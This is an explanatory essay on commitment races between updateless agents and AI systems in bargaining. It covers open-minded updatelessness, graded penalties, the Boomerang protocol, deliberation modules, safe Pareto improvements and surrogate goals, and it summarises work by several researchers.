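Stubborn opponents can be sane and careful. Suppose you start by believing that r is one half, so you always refuse to yield. Another updateless agent starts by believing that four agents in five put r below one third and therefore yield. It expects 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from committing to go straight, which is more than the 3 it could get by waiting, so it commits. The two of you crash, even though each correctly worked out the best policy given its own starting beliefs.

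### An estimate you can't afford to correct

A wrong estimate of r can greatly lower your average payoff. If you put r at one half and it is really one tenth, you refuse and average 0.3, when yielding would have given you 1. If you put it at one fifth and it is really four fifths, you yield and average 1, when refusing would have given you 2.4.

An ordinary learner would notice after enough crashes. An updateless agent can also plan for this, by adopting a policy of refusing at first and yielding once it has crashed often enough to suggest that most opponents are stubborn. But a responsive opponent who expects to meet the agent many times might pose as stubborn. Each crash leaves her with 0 instead of 3, but once the agent starts to yield, she gets 4 instead of 3 in every later meeting. If one crash is enough to change the agent's policy, she makes up the loss in three more meetings.

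You therefore have to decide in advance, using your starting beliefs, whether to let crashes change your mind. If those beliefs make posing seem likely enough, you will attribute every crash to posing and never correct your estimate of r. Soto worries about agents trapped this way, especially AI systems that settle on a policy while they still have odd opinions about other agents.

### Bargaining power against good responses

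Soto thinks the problem is more fundamental than a bad estimate. If you let your action depend on what another agent does, you can respond well and avoid a crash, but you also give that agent a way to influence you. You would have more bargaining power if your action didn't depend on hers, but then you couldn't respond to what she does. An agent faces this trade-off for every piece of information it might acquire.

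The information can even be mathematical, as in Soto's imagined counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, where even counts as heads and odd as tails. If you expect such a bet, you have a reason not to let your choices depend on the digit, but working it out might be useful for something else. If you knew exactly which situations you would need the digit for, you could resolve to use it only in those, but you rarely know that much about your future.

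Soto argues that learning everything and deciding afterwards which facts to use would leave you as exploitable as before, because that decision would itself depend on everything you had learned. If it didn't, you would be updateless again.

There are endless intermediate positions, in which an agent updates on some kinds of information and not others. One reader proposed an agent that updates on what it calculates but not on what it observes. Thinking would then never seem dangerous to the agent, and commitment races would end sensibly. The reader accepted that such an agent would do badly in bets on the digits of pi, but thought such bets would be rare.

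Soto doubted that anyone can draw a sharp line between calculation and observation. He also pointed out that the proposal is safest if everyone adopts it. An agent that updates on its own calculations can work out that a rival has committed, and a rival who expects this has a reason to commit. Drescher's agent suffered the same harm by simulating its predictor.

So no level of updating is best from every starting point, because the best level depends on how many other agents will exploit you and how many will end up in conflict with you. Soto allows that the problem might nearly disappear in practice, since most subjects may be quite safe to think about and agents may learn to recognise the safe ones before doing anything rash. But he puts the chance that most superintelligences would settle on the same level of updatelessness at under 50%.

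Competition might not settle the matter either. Soto compares an updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on the bet with the highest average return and tends to go broke sooner than a more cautious gambler. But an agent that always updates may lose its resources to bullies. DiGiovanni argues in the comments on his 2023 post that competition favours agents whose visible character makes others treat them well, not agents that only act as if they had made a commitment that nobody saw. For example, an agent that pays the mugger when nobody predicted its choice just loses $100.

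### Should updateless agents be in a race at all?

Several readers of Soto's post thought that updatelessness solves the problem he blamed it for. In their view, agents race to commit only if learning about each other's commitments would hurt them. Learning can't hurt an updateless agent, because it can always do what it would have done in ignorance. If it is afraid to learn some fact, that is a sign that it would mishandle the fact and should fix its policy.

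Another reader questioned whether either agent could decide first. Each agent is running a calculation with a fixed result, so however long the calculation takes, the agent only discovers what it was always going to do.

Soto conceded that his picture of a frightened agent was a caricature. An updateless agent can learn anything, but it decides in advance whether to let its actions depend on what it learns, and it can get this wrong. Although the results are fixed, neither agent knows its own result while it is still calculating. If an agent believes that being aggressive makes the other more likely to give way, it has a reason to be aggressive, and perhaps to stop thinking before it finds a reason not to be.

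Information can't hurt an updateless agent by the standard of its own starting beliefs, but the agent can still do badly if those beliefs are wrong. The agent that puts r at one half when it is really one tenth averages 0.3, even though no fact about its opponents can hurt it by that standard.

### Admitting a possibility you had missed

An agent may also never have thought of stubborn opponents. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask in *Open-minded updatelessness* what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of a possibility like this. They use a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first but foresees exactly how Alice will respond. Alice gets 0 if he swerves and she goes straight, −1 if she swerves and he goes straight, and −10 if they crash.

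At first, Alice can imagine only a normal predictor, who makes the best response to her policy. She resolves never to swerve, and expects him to foresee this and give way. But when she sees him go straight, it occurs to her that some predictors might go straight whatever she does. Macé and colleagues call these predictors "crazy", though the term also covers those who have made a mistake. In a more realistic case, the other side might have committed itself because of an idea of fairness that Alice had never considered.

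A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and drives on. An open-minded agent proceeds as follows:

1. It asks what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had it thought of them. Call this p.
2. It works out which policy would have been best with that probability. Never swerving would have averaged −10p, and swerving for a predictor who goes straight would have given −1.
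3. It follows the better policy from now on, so it swerves if p is above one tenth.

Alice is still updateless, because she only corrects her starting beliefs and doesn't treat the predictor's move as evidence about which kind he is. Refusing is better for her only if more than nine in ten predictors are normal, because it gains her 1 against a normal predictor and loses her 9 against a crazy one. With the earlier payoffs, refusing gained 2 and lost 1, so the threshold was one third.

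One objection is that any ability to revise a commitment weakens an agent's bargaining position. A normal predictor can foresee that seeing him go straight will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve. So he goes straight, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 a closed-minded agent would have got. Alice can't tell a crazy predictor from an ordinary bully, so her caution about crazy predictors rewards bullies.

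Macé and colleagues accept that Alice is exploitable in this sense. They show that no rule can always be both unexploitable and best by the agent's corrected beliefs. They also consider an agent that revises its policy except where this would let others exploit it, which in this game means never swerving. If Alice now thinks that p should have been one half, never swerving averages −5 and swerving gives −1. By never swerving, she would accept a much larger loss just to deny the normal predictor his gain. Her revision is a mistake only when judged by beliefs she no longer holds.

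This is a good answer if Alice's corrected beliefs are sound, but Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should set its probabilities when it thinks of something new. She might treat the two kinds of predictor as equally likely because she has no better idea. If only one predictor in a hundred is really crazy, she will get −1 every time, when she could have averaged −0.1 by never swerving.

She could instead have set aside some probability at the start for things she hadn't thought of. That would make a rash commitment less likely, but it wouldn't settle what she should do once she had thought of crazy predictors in particular.

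An open-minded agent may also want to become closed-minded, possibly because others can simulate a closed-minded policy more easily, which makes it a more effective commitment. A reader of Soto's post argued that this doesn't count against open-mindedness, since an open-minded agent with specific evidence of such a danger can take it into account. Without specific evidence, the reader saw no good reason to stop revising. Soto thinks open-mindedness helps an agent find commitments that are likely to do more good than harm, but does not remove the trade-off.

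### Learning slowly

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that agents using updateless decision theory (UDT) need to revise their starting beliefs for a more basic reason, which applies even when nobody threatens them. To be able to learn about many kinds of world, an agent has to start by taking many kinds seriously, and some of them will be nonsense.

Suppose an agent starts by giving a 50% chance to a world run by lizards, who lavishly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse the counterfactual mugger on Earth. The agent then learns that it is on Earth, where there are no such lizards, and meets the mugger. It still refuses to pay, because by its starting beliefs the lizards' reward outweighs everything else. So the theory fails in the case that made it attractive, unless the agent starts with beliefs that suit the problem.

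In another of Demski's examples, the mugger comes back for $100 every week, always citing the same coin toss. Had it landed the other way, he would have brought you $10,000 every week. An updateless agent keeps paying forever, but many people would feel foolish doing so after a hundred weeks. Demski considers a compromise in which the agent judges its policies by beliefs that it slowly updates on what it has seen. It would stay updateless about recent events but eventually update on old ones. In Chicken, such an agent would in time correct a bad estimate of r, though a patient opponent could still try to teach it a false one.

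Demski considers the objection that any updating gives an agent a reason to rebuild itself to update less. He answers that he knows of no proof that a fully updateless agent would keep its own design, and that one with poor starting beliefs might well want to change. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later sketched some basic results on when agents keep their properties over time, including agents that follow several versions of updateless decision theory. But an agent that would keep its own design can still misjudge how many opponents will back down.

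### Why skill elsewhere may not carry over

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that an agent's skill at other problems is weak evidence that it would start with good beliefs about bargaining. Better technology can help two agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't settle which of them should get the larger share when they bargain.

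A bargaining method also works only against particular opponents. An agent that learned to bargain against responsive opponents will find that refusing works, while one that learned against agents who yield will find that early commitment works. Both may have excellent records until they meet each other. Even if they share a decision theory, they may describe the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence.

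DiGiovanni agrees that open-minded updatelessness could save an agent from commitments it would make only because it had overlooked something. But the agent has to work out, in the middle of a negotiation, what it would have been best to commit to beforehand. It also has to convince the other side that it will act on the answer. Others may reasonably doubt that the agent has given up ordinary updating, since updating works well nearly everywhere else.

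The need to convince the other side can also undermine a procedure designed to avoid fights. Suppose two AI systems could agree to make a series of concessions until their demands meet, instead of fighting. If one is confident that the other would back down from a fight, it may decline the procedure, because the other would demand more if it no longer feared a fight. The more timid system could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

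A reader asked DiGiovanni why people should work on such problems now, when more capable AI systems could solve them later. He replied that an AI system may have to make these decisions before it is good at them, and that its developers may already have built bad commitments into it. His example was a system trained to make fair demands and reject unfair ones, with no other safeguards against opponents who won't adapt.

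## How could an agent keep learning without becoming exploitable?

An AI system that has to bargain before it is good at it may act foolishly if it commits early, but others may exploit it if it keeps learning first. The proposals for avoiding both dangers differ in what the agent puts off learning and in how much they depend on the other side.

### Leaving rivals until last

Kokotajlo suggested in the comments on his own post that an agent could keep thinking but resolve early on not to consider what hostile agents might commit to until it has studied bargaining in general and adopted a policy with good properties. Until then it could study game theory and history. In some cultures, for example, anyone could swear an oath and would lose status by breaking it. Societies have also developed ideas of fairness that help people with different interests deal with each other without rewarding bullies.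 The historical record shows how well these ideas worked, including between people who disagreed about what was fair.

An agent that wants to avoid learning what its rivals will do may not know which lines of reasoning to avoid. You can skip the ending of a detective novel because you know which pages it is on, but an agent may have to follow a line of reasoning to find out where it leads, and by then it may have worked out what a rival will do. If its rivals are much like itself, it may learn what they will do just by working out its own policy.

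General knowledge alone can also make a best-responder concede. Suppose an agent studies a demand game for 10 points and learns that 60% of agents claim 6 and the rest claim 5. Claiming 5 would earn it 0.4 × 5 = 2 points on average, while claiming 4 would always earn it 4. It therefore claims 4, less than half, without having thought about any particular rival.

This kind of knowledge is still much safer than knowledge about one rival. Among a million agents, no single agent can noticeably change the percentages, so none has a reason to commit just to influence what you learn. Agents that reason alike are an exception, because their choices change together.

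Studying first doesn't remove the need to commit. A rival can bind herself today and wait for you to think about her. She gains nothing by this if she can see or infer that you will have adopted a firm policy by then. If she can't, your carefully chosen policy may clash with her hasty one. Kokotajlo claimed only that things might mostly work out if agents are smart enough to take this precaution before they stumble on too much information about each other.

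### Committing before you look

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a more definite rule, that an agent should not simulate the other side until it has made its own commitment. Until then, the agent can take its time and learn about anything else.

In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni explains why an agent might follow a rule against looking at another's commitment first, even though looking would prevent a clash. Suppose Alice has stored her bargaining program on a server, and Bob can read it before he chooses his own. Reading it would let him avoid making an incompatible demand. But Alice can add a clause that raises her demand if Bob has read the program, since someone who looks first probably intends to adapt. Bob may therefore prefer to choose without reading it and risk a clash.

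An agent may also have to wait for the technology to make the commitment it wants. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), suggests that while it waits, it could make a few partial commitments and visibly close its information channels, so that others would gain nothing by committing early to influence it. As with the blindfold, the danger is that the other side does the same.

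Two agents that both commit without looking can easily make claims that don't fit together. The April 2025 post tries to limit the damage with graded penalties. Suppose two sides each claim 51% of a pie. In the demand game, both would get nothing. Under the post's rule, each side does the following:

1. It leaves the other side the 49% that it didn't claim, and destroys anything the other side takes beyond that.
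2. It destroys a further half a point of the other side's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51.

Each penalty reduces a share and so triggers another, smaller penalty. The final share x satisfies x = 49 − ½(51 − x), so both sides end up with 47%. By the same calculation, the losses grow quickly as the claims get larger.

| Each side claims | Each side ends up with |
|---|---|
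| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 47% |
| 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 66⅔% | Nothing |

The second step is needed to deter greedy claims, though it may look vindictive. Without it, someone could claim 70% in the hope of meeting a person who claims only 30%, and she would lose nothing if she met you instead. You would cut her share to 49%, which is the most she could have got from you anyway. If she also cuts your share to 30%, the second step takes another 10.5 points from her and leaves her with 38.5%.

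The rule works well only if both sides roughly agree on where the middle is. The post predicts that superintelligent systems will guess each other's claims accurately, but DiGiovanni doubts that they would have the evidence to do so. Each could study the other's past behavior, but the stakes may have been much lower then, and the other may have since changed its mind about how agents like itself reason. You also need to be able to destroy a measured part of the other side's share, which you can't do if the only alternative to agreement is war.

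Within days, the post's author saw that agents might still make an exception for those who had committed without knowing about it, which could restart the race. The author no longer thinks that agents can easily resist influence just by not simulating each other, but still defends the narrower view that graded penalties can prevent a disaster when both sides have committed and their claims overlap slightly.

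A reader suggested not making the exception, because an agent that turns itself into a "rock", able only to repeat its ultimatum, once had a choice. Refusing the rock's offer punishes the decision to become one. If schemers often disguise themselves as innocent rocks, others will learn to suspect every rock. The author thought this might be right, but pointed out that the refusal has to influence the schemer's decision, even if the schemer is too simple to simulate the agent that refuses. That might be possible if a complex agent's decisions rest on simpler reasoning that the schemer can follow.

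### Commitments that come back

An agent could instead look at the other side's commitment while it can still withdraw its own. The proposed Boomerang protocol would allow this. Agents would publish their commitments on a shared platform, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body, which would record when each one arrived. A commitment would become binding only after a fixed period, giving the agent a last chance to withdraw it.

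The proposal uses a version of Chicken in which both drivers lose 100 if they crash. A driver who swerves loses 20, and a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10. Commitments become binding after one minute.

1. One second after the start, Alice publishes a commitment to go straight. A second later, before he has seen hers, Bob publishes the same commitment.
2. They notice the clash and have most of a minute to think about it.
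3. At 53 seconds, Bob submits a sealed final decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice keeps hers. Two seconds later, Alice submits a sealed decision to keep hers.
4. After both deadlines have passed, they reveal their decisions. Alice's commitment becomes binding and Bob swerves.

The seal is a cryptographic code that hides the decision but later proves that nobody has altered it. Anyone who learns a final decision before the deadline can cancel the commitment. This stops Alice from frightening Bob by showing him her decision early, because he would cancel the commitment. The other important rule lets only the later of the two make his decision depend on the other's.

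Whatever Alice has decided, Bob does at least as well with his conditional decision as by refusing to withdraw. He has a reason to refuse only if a reputation for ruthlessness would make others withdraw. If Alice thinks there is a chance r that he will go straight regardless, she averages 10(1 − r) − 100r by keeping her commitment. This is worse than losing 20 by swerving if r is above 3/11, or about 27%. So the protocol relies on each driver expecting the other to follow the convention that the later one gives way.

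Bob avoids a crash but still loses 20 because he was a second too slow. The protocol is designed to keep this race at the start, when a mistake does little harm because both drivers can still withdraw.

A further rule lets Bob offer a better deal, in which they both stop and he publicly declares Alice the braver driver and pays her 1. She would then get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20. But Alice knows he would be better off even if he paid her 19, so she may hold out for more until just before the deadline and leave him no time to make another offer. The proposal suggests a cutoff for new offers, so that both know which offer is the last. If Alice is a best-responder, though, the cutoff shifts the advantage to Bob, who can wait until the last moment and offer her barely more than 10.

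Sealing a decision could also become a race, because an agent that seals early hints that it hasn't changed its mind. The protocol would need to ban early sealing. Alice could also get around the secrecy rule by announcing her decision and paying someone trustworthy to seal it for her. If that person keeps the code secret, nobody can cancel the decision by proving what it was, but Bob may well believe her. And if she can bind herself somewhere else, she doesn't need the platform.

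### Listening to reasons

A reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested committing to a bargaining method instead of a demand. When you bargain with someone, you would both agree on a description of the situation, using everything you know by then, and apply a standard formula for dividing the gains. You could keep learning about the world because new facts would go into the formula.

Unfortunately, there is more than one standard formula for dividing gains. Suppose two players can share 100 points, but the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could get, which is about 67 for the first and 33 for the second. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than its own formula allows,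 then meet many years later and end up in an all-out war.

The reader therefore added that you would drop your method only if the other side's reasons convinced a trusted "deliberation module", a part of you that examines arguments. Kokotajlo liked the idea but said the module must be neither a coward nor a bully. It should consider general principles and natural points of agreement, not which answer would currently benefit you most.

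In the example, the second player might argue that her limit is irrelevant to an even split because she can use all 50 points. The module can consider this argument, but it should give no weight to her commitment to demand 50. A useful check is whether the argument would be just as good if she hadn't made that commitment.

An opponent who can't get a threat past the module may try to disguise it as an argument. Kokotajlo discussed this danger for a similar device, a filter that detects when someone is exploiting the agent. An adversary with a copy of the agent could test tricks on the copy until one got through. He suggested that the filter treat anything found this way as exploitation, so that the agent would be vulnerable only if it didn't know the adversary had a copy. He also thought the agent could improve the filter over time, as long as it applied the filter to its own reasoning about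 the changes.

But a stricter filter will reject more good arguments, and two agents with strict filters may never persuade each other of anything. The other side can also refuse to wait. Salespeople say an offer is good only today because they don't want the customer to go home and think. An agent that always insists on time to deliberate will miss some bargains, but if it makes exceptions for deadlines, others can get around its protection by setting one.

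Others also need to know that the module ignores pressure, since otherwise they have a reason to apply it. Kokotajlo thought the idea was reasonable but wanted stronger evidence that it was safe, because several commitments that had once seemed good to him had turned out to be dangerous.

### Making failure less terrible

Bargaining can still fail under any of these arrangements. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however the bargaining would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that send representatives to bargain for them. Even brilliant representatives may fail to agree, which may lead to war.

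Suppose two AI systems are bargaining over something worth 100. If they don't agree, they fight. Each is equally likely to win, and the fight destroys 60. The winner gets 40 and the loser gets nothing, so they average 20 each. Now suppose they agree in advance to replace any fight with a simulated one they both trust. The simulated winner takes all 100, so they average 50 each. Even the loser is no worse off than after a real fight.

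They also have to keep making and accepting the same demands as before. If they would have agreed on 70 and 30, they still do. The change helps only when they would otherwise have fought, and it doesn't require them to decide what is fair.

Demanding more becomes tempting once failure does less damage. Suppose the other system is sure to accept an even split, but would give you 60 with probability p. If refusal leads to a real fight, which leaves you with 20, demanding 60 gets you an average of 60p + 20(1 − p), which is more than 50 only if p is above three quarters. If refusal leads to a simulated fight, which leaves you with 50, the average is 60p + 50(1 − p), which is more than 50 for any p above zero. If the other system kept its promise to bargain as though the fight were real, it would lose because you demanded more.

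The solution is to offer the gentler alternative only to someone who makes the same demand she would have made without the offer. DiGiovanni points out in *Taboo “equilibrium”* that this differs from promising to lower your demand whenever there is a clash. That promise would encourage her to ask for more, but under this condition asking for more would disqualify her. However, this works only if you can check what she would have demanded without the offer.

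An agent can also use a surrogate goal, which is something it deliberately starts to care about so that others will threaten that instead of what it originally valued. Take the arsonist who demands $100, has to spend $100 in effort and risk to burn down your $100,000 house, and gets paid 49% of the time. Suppose you let an AI system decide whether to pay, and it treats the loss of a worthless shed as being as bad as the loss of the house, so it gives in equally often to threats against either. If burning the shed costs the arsonist only $99, she prefers to threaten the shed.

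She still doesn't profit, since 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 99 is about −1.5. But if she makes the threat anyway and carries it out whenever the system refuses, you lose $49 on average, plus the shed when the system refuses. If she had threatened the house, you would have lost about $51,000 on average. Using the shed this way works only if she believes that the system cares about it.

### What can wait and what can't

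In reply to Kokotajlo, DiGiovanni argued that people should mostly leave the choice of bargaining policy to smarter AI systems, and make sure safeguards like these are in place before it is too late. Kokotajlo agreed that designers could put off much of the choice, and added that the AI systems could too.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, published a plan for this work in April 2026. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to. He worries that people or earlier AI systems might accidentally make this impossible. For example, developers might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt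 a surrogate goal.

Surrogate goals would let an agent delay other decisions, but they may also work only if the agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already cares about the shed has a reason to be careful about provoking threats against it. If the agent instead chooses its demands first, knowing that any threats will later target something it doesn't yet care about, it lacks that reason and can be reckless.

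An agent may have reasons not to take part in a safe Pareto improvement even if everyone would gain from it. The other side, whether or not it takes part itself, might bargain harder because the agent is willing to take part. The two sides might also want different improvements and then have to bargain over which one to use. A later post, described on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page (2026), adds that an agent may opt out to signal that it is aggressive.

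According to DiGiovanni's agenda, a 2024 paper he wrote with Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé gives conditions under which each agent would choose to use safe Pareto improvements. Under these conditions, no agent does worse than if it had fully accepted the other's demands. But the proof assumes that agents commit independently of each other and can check how the other would have acted in different circumstances. It also assumes that they don't expect agents who opt out to punish them for taking part. The agenda treats all of these assumptions as open to question. For instance, an agent might avoid learning the details of your policy for fear of exploitation, but still bargain harder against anyone known to use safe Pareto improvements. Others could then exploit your willingness to use them.

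It is also unclear what "the same demands as before" means. An agent might demand 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but only because it expected a safe Pareto improvement to be available. If it had known from the start that the other side would refuse, it might have demanded 50%. Expecting the improvement would then have raised its demand and made a real fight more likely. Researchers disagree about whether agents need to rule out this effect.

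The Center plans to test whether current AI models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to persuade AI companies to keep the option open where this takes few resources. It also hopes to have AI systems do some of the research. So far, its researchers have found models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given plenty of background material.

### If nobody else joins in

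The proposals differ most in what happens when the other side ignores them.

| What you do | If only you do it | If both sides do it |
|---|---|---|
| Study bargaining before rivals | You choose a better policy, but a rival can commit while you study | Both choose better policies, which may still clash |
| Commit before looking | A best-responder who looks adapts to you, but a stubborn rival may clash with you | Small overlaps do limited damage if both use graded penalties |
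| Use the Boomerang protocol | Your rival binds herself elsewhere, and only you can back down | The later one usually backs down |
| Use a deliberation module | It helps only if your rival gives reasons and waits | They may agree, if their modules accept similar arguments |
| Offer a simulated fight | You bargain as you would have done anyway | A failed bargain does much less harm |
| Adopt a surrogate goal | You get most of the benefit if your rival believes you | Both are protected |

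The Boomerang protocol depends the most on other agents joining. With the payoffs above, a driver who uses it against someone who has committed herself outside the protocol loses 20, while the other driver gains 10. Its supporters would have to persuade the most important agents to join first and hope the rest followed.

A simulated fight is much safer to offer unilaterally, as long as the offer doesn't change how others bargain with you. A surrogate goal doesn't even need the other side's agreement, because the arsonist switches to the shed for her own benefit. But neither gets you a larger share. A best-responder that would have accepted 1 point out of 100 still accepts 1, so it also needs a better bargaining policy, which it can find itself or leave to a wiser successor to choose.
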